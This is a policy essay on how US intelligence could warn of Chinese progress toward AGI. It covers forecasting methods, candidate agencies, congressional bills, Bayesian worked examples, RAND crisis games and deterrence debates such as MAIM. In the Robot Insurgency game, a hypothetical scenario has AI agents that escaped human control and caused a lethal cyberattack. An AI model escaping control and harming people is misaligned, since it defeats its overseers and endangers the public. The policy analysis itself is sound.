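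A competing team can expose shared assumptions, but it can also add new ones if its members are badly chosen. In 1976, George H. W. Bush, the director of central intelligence, let three groups of outside experts use secret evidence to challenge the intelligence agencies' estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Critics had complained, with some justification, that the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force in the 1960s. Two of the groups examined air defense and missile accuracy. The third, usually called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives.

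Most of Team B's members already took a darker view of Soviet aims than the agencies did, and they concluded that Moscow was seeking military superiority. They expected it to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When they found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting American submarines, they suggested that one might exist anyway. Somebody leaked their findings to the press, and opponents of arms control used them for years.

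A better exercise for AI would have one team argue that China was closer than the agencies thought and another that it was further away. Both teams would see the same evidence, and each would include people who already disagreed with one another. They should work on narrow questions, such as how many chips DeepSeek can use, because ideology is more likely to influence the answers to broad questions about intentions.

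Stating confidence separately from probability would also help. US analysts are supposed to do this under current standards, which define "likely" as a chance of roughly 55 to 80 percent. They could say that a Chinese crash program is very unlikely, but that they have only moderate confidence in this judgment because they have few sources inside the government. People could still quote the probability without the confidence level. In 1956, officials could read about the agencies' doubts, but the forecast of 700 bombers was easier to remember.

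Scoring forecasts afterward would make it easier to notice when someone keeps exaggerating or dismissing a threat. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a Chinese company will match today's best American model within six months, and another gives 30 percent. They score 0.04 and 0.49 if it happens, and 0.64 and 0.09 if it does not. One result could be luck, so the agencies would need to average many forecasts.

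AI suits this method better than Soviet missiles did. Analysts did not learn until 1961 how wrong their missile forecasts had been, but tests of new Chinese models can check AI forecasts every few months. Forecasts of government intentions are harder to score, though Chan's three signs could be turned into forecasts with dates, such as whether Beijing will pool its companies' chips by the end of 2027. The commission could make similar forecasts in its annual reports, and so could its critics.

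## Which US agency should be responsible for this warning?

No US agency has clear responsibility for warning that AGI is near. The Director of National Intelligence comes closest and is probably the best choice, because no other official can set priorities for all the intelligence agencies. But the current director, Jay Clayton, also runs a White House task force whose job is to keep America ahead in AI, so it is awkward for him to judge whether America is ahead.

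### Current orders

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the government to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. It names the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office as participants, but puts none of them in charge. For related work, it puts the Defense Department in charge of comparing how far each country's military and intelligence agencies have adopted AI, and CAISI in charge of evaluating American and foreign models.

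CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints much of the plan with comments from the think tank's researchers. Vivek Chilukuri points out that the intelligence agencies usually study foreign technology while the Commerce Department studies American technology, and that the government rarely combines the two. Officials need both to estimate how many months China is behind the United States.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on June 2, has the NSA's director decide which American models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified testing process. Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to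 create a licensing requirement. The NSA could learn a good deal about unreleased models this way, but a model that excelled at AI research might never be covered if it was only ordinary at hacking.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closest to assigning responsibility for AGI warning. Trump signed it on June 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum directs the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI, including chips, models, uses and government policies that threaten the United States. It also directs the secretary of state to plan how to share the findings with allies.

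This is a broad order to study foreign AI, but it does not mention AGI or warning. It sets no deadline for the DNI's work and requires no report, whereas many of the memorandum's other tasks are due within 90 or 120 days. A classified annex, due by early September, may have added details. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, even though the department's CAISI has publicly tested more Chinese models than any other government body. An agency could obey this order fully and still leave nobody responsible for telling the president that a Chinese company had automated its research.

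### What the annual threat assessments cover

US intelligence agencies publish a joint assessment of threats to the country each year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), as quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, said China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It also said the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online.

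AI received more attention in March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* adds that they mentioned the 2030 goal again and reported that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars.

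These judgments do not amount to a warning about AGI. China could become the most influential AI power by selling cheap, useful models around the world while staying months behind the frontier. It could also build AGI in secret and have little influence at first.

An annual report is also too slow. ODNI's 2026 assessment used information available by March 14. Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between June and August, so anyone relying on the public assessment would have to wait for the next edition to learn how the agencies assessed them. Officials presumably received classified updates in the meantime.

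The warning job might fit in the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the DNI's office. The council prepared the assessment with the other agencies, partly to provide strategic warning. It also oversees National Intelligence Estimates, so it already has a procedure for recording disagreements between agencies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

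Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. It is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

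None of these public descriptions includes warning about foreign AI. The named members' expertise in consumer protection, military technology and hiring also suits a different purpose. Clayton could still use the task force to help with warning. He is in regular contact with the companies through the White House accord, and he can compare what their executives tell him with what the agencies report about China.

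His two roles could also distort the intelligence. If analysts concluded that China was two years behind, that would weaken the case for speeding up American development, which the task force might favor. If they concluded that China had caught up, the task force would appear to have failed. Analysts who work for Clayton would know this when writing their assessments. They might not change their findings because of it, but readers would have reason to wonder whether they had.

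### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving parts of the work to three different sets of officials.

| Proposal | Who would do the work | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Threat Assessment Act | The DNI | One National Intelligence Estimate within 180 days |
| China AI Power Report Act | The secretaries of commerce and state | A report within 180 days, then one a year for three years |
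| AGI Preparedness Initiative | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Continuous monitoring and a classified assessment at least once a year |

The *China AI Threat Assessment Act* would require an estimate on Chinese AI from the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the most suitable author, but the estimate would mostly cover subjects other than progress toward AGI. Representatives Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House in December 2025, and the House referred it to its intelligence committee. The estimate would examine political and ethnic bias in Chinese systems, their use in surveillance and influence campaigns, the risks of their spread, and their training data and model designs. The DNI could meet every requirement without estimating how close any Chinese developer was to AGI, and a single estimate would soon be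 out of date.

The *China AI Power Report Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill from Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require a better report. It would cover how much computing went into each important Chinese model, how the model compares with the best American ones, and whether the model could "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research, the ability that matters most for AGI warning. It would also cover China's total computing power, including smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Much of the report would be public, so outside experts could look for mistakes.

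The bill has two weaknesses as a warning system. It calls for 16 assessments, on subjects ranging from the machines that clean silicon wafers to the price of humanoid robots, and a sign of AGI could easily get lost among them. The Commerce Department would also have to assess how well the export controls it runs are working, so an official who reported that China had plenty of smuggled chips would be reporting a failure by their own department.

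Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) is the only one of the three proposals built around AGI. He offered it in June for the annual defense bill. A Pentagon team would "continuously monitor" the progress of China and other adversaries toward AGI, with help from the DIA, NSA and CIA. The team would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, important people and expected dates.

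Some of the proposal's details would be useful whichever agency did the work. The Pentagon would define several levels of AGI by what systems can do, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or improving AI, and use them to guide intelligence collection. This would help because there is no agreed threshold for AGI. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or equivalent experience, and some would spend 90 days or more working at AI companies and laboratories.

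But the team would track only military and intelligence applications. China's best models come from commercial companies, which may reach AGI before any army has a use for it. The initiative would also assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secret project to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse recommended separating the people who track rivals from the people who build AGI. This proposal would put the tracking and the plans for a project under the same official, even though a high estimate of China's progress would be the best argument for the project.

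Congress has already ordered some work on AGI at the Pentagon. The defense act for fiscal 2026 required a steering committee there to study where advanced AI is heading, including what adversaries are doing. The committee is mainly for planning, so it does not settle which agency should issue warnings.

If Congress does not pass these proposals before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse, and members would have to reintroduce them.

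### Comparing the candidates

The table compares seven candidates for the warning job. Its judgments about expertise are rough because the intelligence agencies keep their staff numbers secret.

| Candidate | Relevant authority | Its own collection | AI expertise | Independence from policy | Access to American companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNI | Sets priorities for all the agencies | None | Small staff | Reduced by the task force | Good, through the task force |
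| CIA | Analyzes foreign countries using every kind of source | Spies abroad | Growing | Fairly good | Voluntary |
| NSA | Intercepts foreign signals; designates covered models | Intercepted communications | Strong on cyber | Part of the Defense Department | Voluntary model testing |
| DIA | Studies foreign militaries | Attachés and physical measurements | Mostly military uses | Part of the Defense Department | Limited |
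| Energy Department | Studies foreign nuclear and energy technology | Little | National laboratories | Develops AI itself | Research partnerships |
| CAISI | Tests models | No secret collection | Strong on testing | Part of the Commerce Department | Very good, but voluntary |
| New techno-economic center | Whatever Congress or the DNI gave it | None at first | Would have to recruit | Depends on its design | Unknown |

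The CIA is the best alternative to the DNI. It can recruit a source inside a Chinese company, and its analysts routinely combine spies' reports with intercepts, satellite pictures and public papers. It also doesn't equip an army or run export controls, so it has less reason to slant the warning. But an agency that collects much of the evidence may become too attached to its own reading of it, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

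The NSA may soon know more about unreleased American models than any other intelligence agency. But it mainly reports what it learns from intercepted communications rather than assessing all the evidence. If it were responsible for AGI warning, it might also pay too much attention to cyberattacks, which it understands best. The DIA would have a similar bias toward weapons.

The Energy Department's specialists were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, and its laboratories have secure computers for testing a stolen model. But under NSPM-11, the department must also develop AI for national security missions through its Genesis Mission, so it would be judging foreign rivals to its own work.

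CAISI is probably the best agency at measuring a model it can run. It would be a poor choice to take responsibility for this warning, though, because most of the important evidence about a secret project would be classified and come from other agencies. Foreign developers might also become less willing to deal with CAISI if they thought it was collecting intelligence for the CIA. It would be more useful testing models and explaining the results.

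A new center could bring together people who study chips, companies, trade and foreign governments, as the Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed for technology and economics in general. This would address Chilukuri's complaint well that nobody compares the two countries properly. But a center that needed a new law, a building and a staff might not open until 2028, and the forecasters who expect faster progress think AI will have taken over AI research before then.

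The DNI could avoid some of the delay, because a 2004 law lets the director create intelligence centers for particular subjects without waiting for Congress. But a later director could abolish such a center. The 2025 plan to reorganize the DNI's office called for merging its smaller centers on weapons proliferation and cyber threats into other parts of the organization.

### How independent would the owner be?

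Two dismissals in 2025 suggest that no part of the system is safe from political pressure. In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, removed Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was removing people who had politicized intelligence. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse. The DIA had made a preliminary judgment in June that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months, while Trump said they had destroyed it.

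The officials who ordered these dismissals may have had other reasons, and neither case shows that analysts changed a judgment. But anyone who had to report that China had overtaken the United States in AI, or that it was far from doing so, would probably remember the dismissals. This is a particular problem for the DNI's office, because a joint warning would normally come from the council, but moving the job to the DIA would not solve it.

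Access to companies could also depend on politics. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on AI. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. If a leading American developer lost its contracts, the warning team might keep some access under an exception, but only while an agency head was willing to defend it.

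### A committee for atomic intelligence

In the late 1940s, no single part of the US government knew enough about foreign nuclear weapons. The CIA had human sources, the Air Force flew the planes that collected radioactive dust, the Atomic Energy Commission knew how a bomb worked, and diplomats heard rumors about reactors.

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee brought together specialists from several agencies, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission. A member agency could bring evidence that was too secret to circulate widely and ask the others what it meant. For example, the Air Force might report the particles in a sample, and the commission's scientists could explain what kind of bomb would produce them. The committee then wrote technical findings that the agencies could use in their joint estimates. Other analysts had to judge what the foreign government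 intended.

This division of labor would suit AI. CAISI could explain what a test score means, the NSA could supply the intercepted communications of the company that built the model, and the CIA could say whether its own source was reliable. The Commerce Department could add records of chip sales. Neither CAISI nor the department's export control bureau is an intelligence agency, but the Atomic Energy Commission was also a civilian body with other duties.

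The comparison fails on expertise. The commission's laboratories had designed America's nuclear weapons, but nobody in the government has trained a frontier model, so a committee on AI would have to borrow experts from outside the government. NSPM-11 ordered work to begin by early October on a reserve of outside AI specialists, who could help if secrecy and conflict-of-interest rules allowed it.

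The committee's record is mixed. It was right about Israel's Dimona site in 1960, but later reports did not reflect its finding. A committee's findings are of little use if the people who write the next estimate don't read them.

The committee failed to resolve the dispute over Iraq's tubes, the kind of technical question it was supposed to answer. The New York Times reported in 2004 that the committee discussed the tubes in August 2002 without reaching a conclusion, and that follow-up meetings did not take place. A committee on AI would therefore need a deadline for each question and someone with the power to call a meeting even if a member wanted to wait.

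### Should one official be responsible?

The case for one responsible official is partly arithmetic. Suppose analysts put the chance that a Chinese company has a secret AGI project at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A CIA source reports that the company has moved its best researchers to one building. The NSA notices that the company has stopped sharing test results with a close partner. Commerce records suggest that it has rented far more computing power abroad than its products need. Assume the CIA and NSA signs are each three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't, and the Commerce sign is four times as likely.

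| Evidence considered | Odds | Chance of a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three signs | 1 to 19 | 5 percent |
| CIA sign only | 3 to 19 | 14 percent |
| NSA sign only | 3 to 19 | 14 percent |
| Commerce sign only | 4 to 19 | 17 percent |
| All three signs, if independent | 36 to 19 | 65 percent |

Each agency, judging from its own evidence, would be right to think the project unlikely. Only somebody who saw all the evidence would know it had become more likely than not.

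The same person would also have to check whether the signs were independent. Preparing for an ordinary product launch might lead a company to move staff, keep its results private and rent more computers. The three signs together would then be little stronger as evidence than any one alone, and 65 percent would be a serious overestimate.

Clear responsibility also makes analysts less likely to assume that someone else is watching, as they did before India's 1974 nuclear test. This mistake seems especially likely with AI. The CIA could reasonably assume that CAISI was following Chinese models, and CAISI that the CIA was following the ones CAISI could not test.

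The main argument against making one office responsible is that it can be wrong for years, especially if other agencies stop doing their own analysis. If only the Air Force had been allowed to estimate Soviet missile numbers in 1960, the Army and Navy's more accurate figure might never have reached the president. One office is also easier to pressure than several, because a president who dislikes its judgments has to replace only one person.

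There is also the practical objection that agencies protect their best sources and may hold back information if another office writes the report and takes the credit. The DNI can order them to share it, but cannot easily tell what they have left out.

The argument from India is about who must issue a warning, and these objections are mostly about who may make judgments, so the government could make one official responsible for warnings and still let every agency analyze the evidence. The best candidate is probably a senior analyst on the National Intelligence Council who works full time on AI, with a joint committee to settle technical questions. Any member agency should be able to attach a dissent with its evidence, and the congressional intelligence committees should receive both the warning and any dissent.

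That analyst should not work for the Super Intelligence Force, and the task force should not see draft warnings before the agencies have agreed on them. Clayton would still be in charge of both the analyst and the task force. Trump could separate them properly by giving the task force to somebody else, but the DNI would then lose some of his contact with AI companies. CAISI could provide most of what the analyst needed from those companies.

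The analyst could adapt the better parts of the proposals in Congress. Harrigan's levels of AGI would give collectors something definite to look for, and the Senate bill's question about automated research would be a good place to start. The analyst could update a short judgment every month and whenever a model or a secret report changed it substantially. Each update should include the date of the latest evidence, so officials could see whether that evidence predated the newest Chinese model.

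## How certain would a warning have to be before leaders acted on it?

The certainty leaders need from a warning depends on what they would do about it. A 2 percent chance that China had a secret AGI project could justify looking harder for one. Bombing a Chinese data center could be a mistake even if the project certainly existed, because China could retaliate and the project might survive. RAND has used crisis games to explore how officials might choose between such responses.

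### The Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a game in which players advised the president on a crisis in two stages. They first received US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

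Both stages depended on technical claims. Even if the reports about China's decision were right, 12 months might be far too short. The American company could have been wrong about its own model, and it had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted help. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims and quickly assess whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. They also wanted an agreed way for officials and AI companies to work together. To speed up American developers, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

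The players disagreed mostly about what AGI would do. Those who expected whoever built it first to gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive responses, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently.

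Better intelligence could have confirmed the Chinese program's budget and deadline, but not whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage.

### What the games can show

Girven, who also works at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. He said their purpose was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND has since run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

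The Robot Insurgency exercise shows why a warning has to identify the right threat. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, players wanted China's help to lock down networks. Because they could not easily do both, they looked for "no-regret" steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that attackers might have compromised. In the second stage, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack.

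RAND Europe and its partners ran similar exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments relied on what the AI developer chose to share.

These games are good for learning which questions officials would ask and which tools they would lack, but they are weak evidence of what a president would do. Each lasts two hours, and only 17 of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former officials, while the rest were analysts. Players also know that a crisis is coming, so they have less reason to dismiss a warning than an official who has heard many false alarms. The games also can't show how likely their scenarios are.

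### How two signs can change the odds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 similar companies have a secret AGI project. Before looking at any evidence, analysts should put the chance that the company they are watching has one at 2 percent. They then find an indicator that would appear 80 percent of the time if the project existed and 10 percent of the time if it did not. Later, they find a second indicator of equal strength.

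| Evidence | Companies with a project | Companies without one | Chance of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indicators yet | 20 | 980 | 2 percent |
| First indicator | 16 | 98 | 14 percent |
| Both indicators, if independent | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57 percent |
| Both indicators, if related | 14.4 | 58.8 | 20 percent |

The first indicator is eight times as likely to appear at a company with a project as at one without. But so few companies have a project that a company showing the indicator still probably doesn't have one. Checking for a second, independent indicator rules out most of the remaining companies without a project.

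The last row shows what happens if the indicators are related. Suppose a spy reports that a company has started a secret AGI project, and an intercepted call seems to confirm it. If both reports come from the same boastful executive, the call adds little, because people would probably repeat the boast whether or not it was true. The table assumes that the second indicator follows the first 90 percent of the time if there is a project and 60 percent of the time if there isn't. If the second report merely repeated the first, the chance of a project would stay at 14 percent.

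The starting estimate matters too. An official who already believed that China was racing to AGI might start at 10 percent, and two independent indicators would raise that estimate to 88 percent. Two people can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to do.

Leaders also need to know how soon a project might succeed and what would follow if it did. Suppose there is a 57 percent chance that the project exists, a 20 percent chance that, if it exists, it would reach AGI within a year, and a 30 percent chance that reaching AGI by then would give China a decisive advantage. The chance of all three is about 3 percent. A briefing that gave only the first figure would make the danger seem far more likely than it was.

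### Matching the response to the warning

In principle, leaders should act when the chance that the threat is real, multiplied by the harm their action would then prevent, exceeds the harm the action itself would do, including its expense. Suppose a hostile AGI would do 100 units of harm. A defensive measure that does 1 unit of harm and prevents a tenth of the AGI's harm is worthwhile if the chance of the threat is above 10 percent. A military strike that does 60 units of harm on average, mainly through the risk of war, and has an even chance of preventing all of the AGI's harm would prevent only 50 units on average, so it would not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain.

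Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the rule helps explain why some responses need much more certainty than others. The thresholds below are rough judgments, and they refer to the chance of a serious threat rather than the chance that a project exists.

| Response | Chance of a serious threat that might justify it | Cost if the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligence collection | A few percent | Less attention to other targets |
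| Private diplomacy | About 10 percent | Possible exposure of a source |
| Defensive preparation | About 10 percent, or less if it is useful anyway | Money and staff time |
| Tighter export controls | Better than even | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Sabotage | Near certainty that the danger is close | Retaliation against American AI projects |
| Military strikes | Perhaps no level of certainty | War between nuclear powers |

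Private diplomacy may also produce evidence, because American officials can ask China about a suspected project and watch how it responds. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. But a detailed question could help China work out who or what had revealed the project.

Export controls work slowly and do not remove chips a company already has, so they would do little against a program due to finish in 12 months. Officials who wanted them to have much effect would have to tighten them early, when the evidence is usually weakest.

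Defensive preparation is the easiest response to justify, because hospitals and power companies need to fix their software whether the attacker is a Chinese AGI, a criminal using a downloaded model or an AI that has escaped control. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable also looked for "no regrets" steps, since they could not agree on when AGI would arrive.

### Should the United States prepare to intervene?

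Stokes's proposed exercise would test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. The second phase seems the most likely time for an intervention, but it is hard to recognize if AGI emerges gradually. The exercise would still be worth running, partly because it might persuade officials that none of their options would work.

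In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI, and they want governments to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a government would start with espionage and, if its rival kept going, move on to covert sabotage of training runs, then cyberattacks on data centers and finally physical strikes.

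The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on warning. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear trigger for a response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of successful deterrence, and argues that the sabotage proposal does not yet meet the conditions.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold. They propose acting against fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive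 it would have to be.

Autonomous research is a much better threshold than AGI, but most of the evidence for it would be inside the company doing it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. An agency studying a hostile laboratory from outside would be much less certain, and it might also have little time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, but acknowledge a critic's argument that it could take days or weeks.

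In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because data centers are large, poorly secured and dependent on fragile supply chains. Both arguments could be right, because delaying one project is much easier than destroying a country's ability to develop AI.

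But delay might not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a country loses much the same thing by giving up its AI program as by having a rival destroy it, so it may prefer to keep the program and risk its destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a rival by forcing it to spend money on protection, and would push it toward less dangerous methods.

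They also argue that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without their proposal. This is partly right, since a frightened government might attack regardless of its official policy. But a declared policy of sabotage would probably make a false warning more dangerous, because officials would have attack plans ready and a reason to use them early.

Game theory does not settle whether the United States and China should sabotage each other or show restraint. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a model in which the two countries each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue instead that mutual restraint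 is the rational choice for each country. Such results depend on the assumed payoffs and on whether the countries expect to deal with each other again. Restraint is easier to sustain if each side can tell when the other is cheating, so good intelligence could help prevent sabotage as well as plan it.

### Riding out a rival's AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States hard to defeat, whoever reaches AGI first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. They would do this by making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr proposes something similar, and adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programs.

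Leaders would need much less certainty to choose rideout than sabotage, because most rideout measures would be useful even if the warning were false. Rideout would fail if AGI quickly produced a weapon that no preparation could withstand. Mazarr thinks this unlikely because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and many advantages to take years to become usable. Some recent forecasts of automated AI research make gradual progress less certain, but new weapons would still take time to build and test.

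Resilience could also cause false warnings in Beijing. Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that a surprise attack could not destroy it. Chinese analysts who lost sight of data centers might conclude that the United States was hiding an AGI project. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see some kinds of protection as a drastic escalation. Backup power and better cybersecurity would be less alarming, so they are a better place to start.

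### When a false warning is dangerous

A false warning helped make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. A similar mistake about China could start a war with a nuclear-armed country.

The Soviet Union came closer to such a mistake in the early 1980s. In 1981, its intelligence services began a program called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack by the West. Officers abroad had to watch for lights burning late in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues in London sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. In November 1983, NATO practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to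 war. An agency that rewarded its staff for finding signs of AGI could also end up with alarming reports that its staff did not believe.

### False alarms and ignored warnings

Even honest analysts would raise many false alarms about a rare threat. In the earlier illustration, an agency that alerted the president after the first indicator would be wrong about 98 of 114 companies. If it waited for both independent indicators, it would be wrong less than half the time, but it would miss about 7 of the 20 real projects. A sensible compromise is to collect more intelligence after the first indicator and alert the president only when the evidence is stronger.

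Israel's experience in 1973 shows how a false alarm can weaken the next warning. That spring, Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the government called up some reserves at considerable expense. No attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and he was more persuasive because he had been right in the spring. Israel ordered a large mobilization only on the morning of October 6, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

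Leaders may also reject a sound warning because it contradicts what they already believe. Joseph Stalin received dozens of warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, some from a spy in the German air ministry. He suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into a war, and some of the predicted dates had already passed without an attack. A president could similarly resist a warning about AGI after promising that America was far ahead, or after hearing several wrong predictions of when AGI would arrive.

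Other warnings look wrong because people acted on them. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and so little went wrong that many people concluded the danger had been imaginary. The repairs probably prevented some damage, but countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, so some of the work was probably unnecessary.

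The same uncertainty would follow a successful warning about AGI. If American diplomats privately confronted Beijing and no Chinese AGI appeared, the diplomacy might have worked or the project might never have existed. Scoring the analysts' forecast would not help, because a correct warning that stopped the project would count as a mistake. Analysts could instead write down beforehand what they would expect to see in each case. A canceled project, for example, might leave researchers looking for new jobs and thousands of chips suddenly available for rent.
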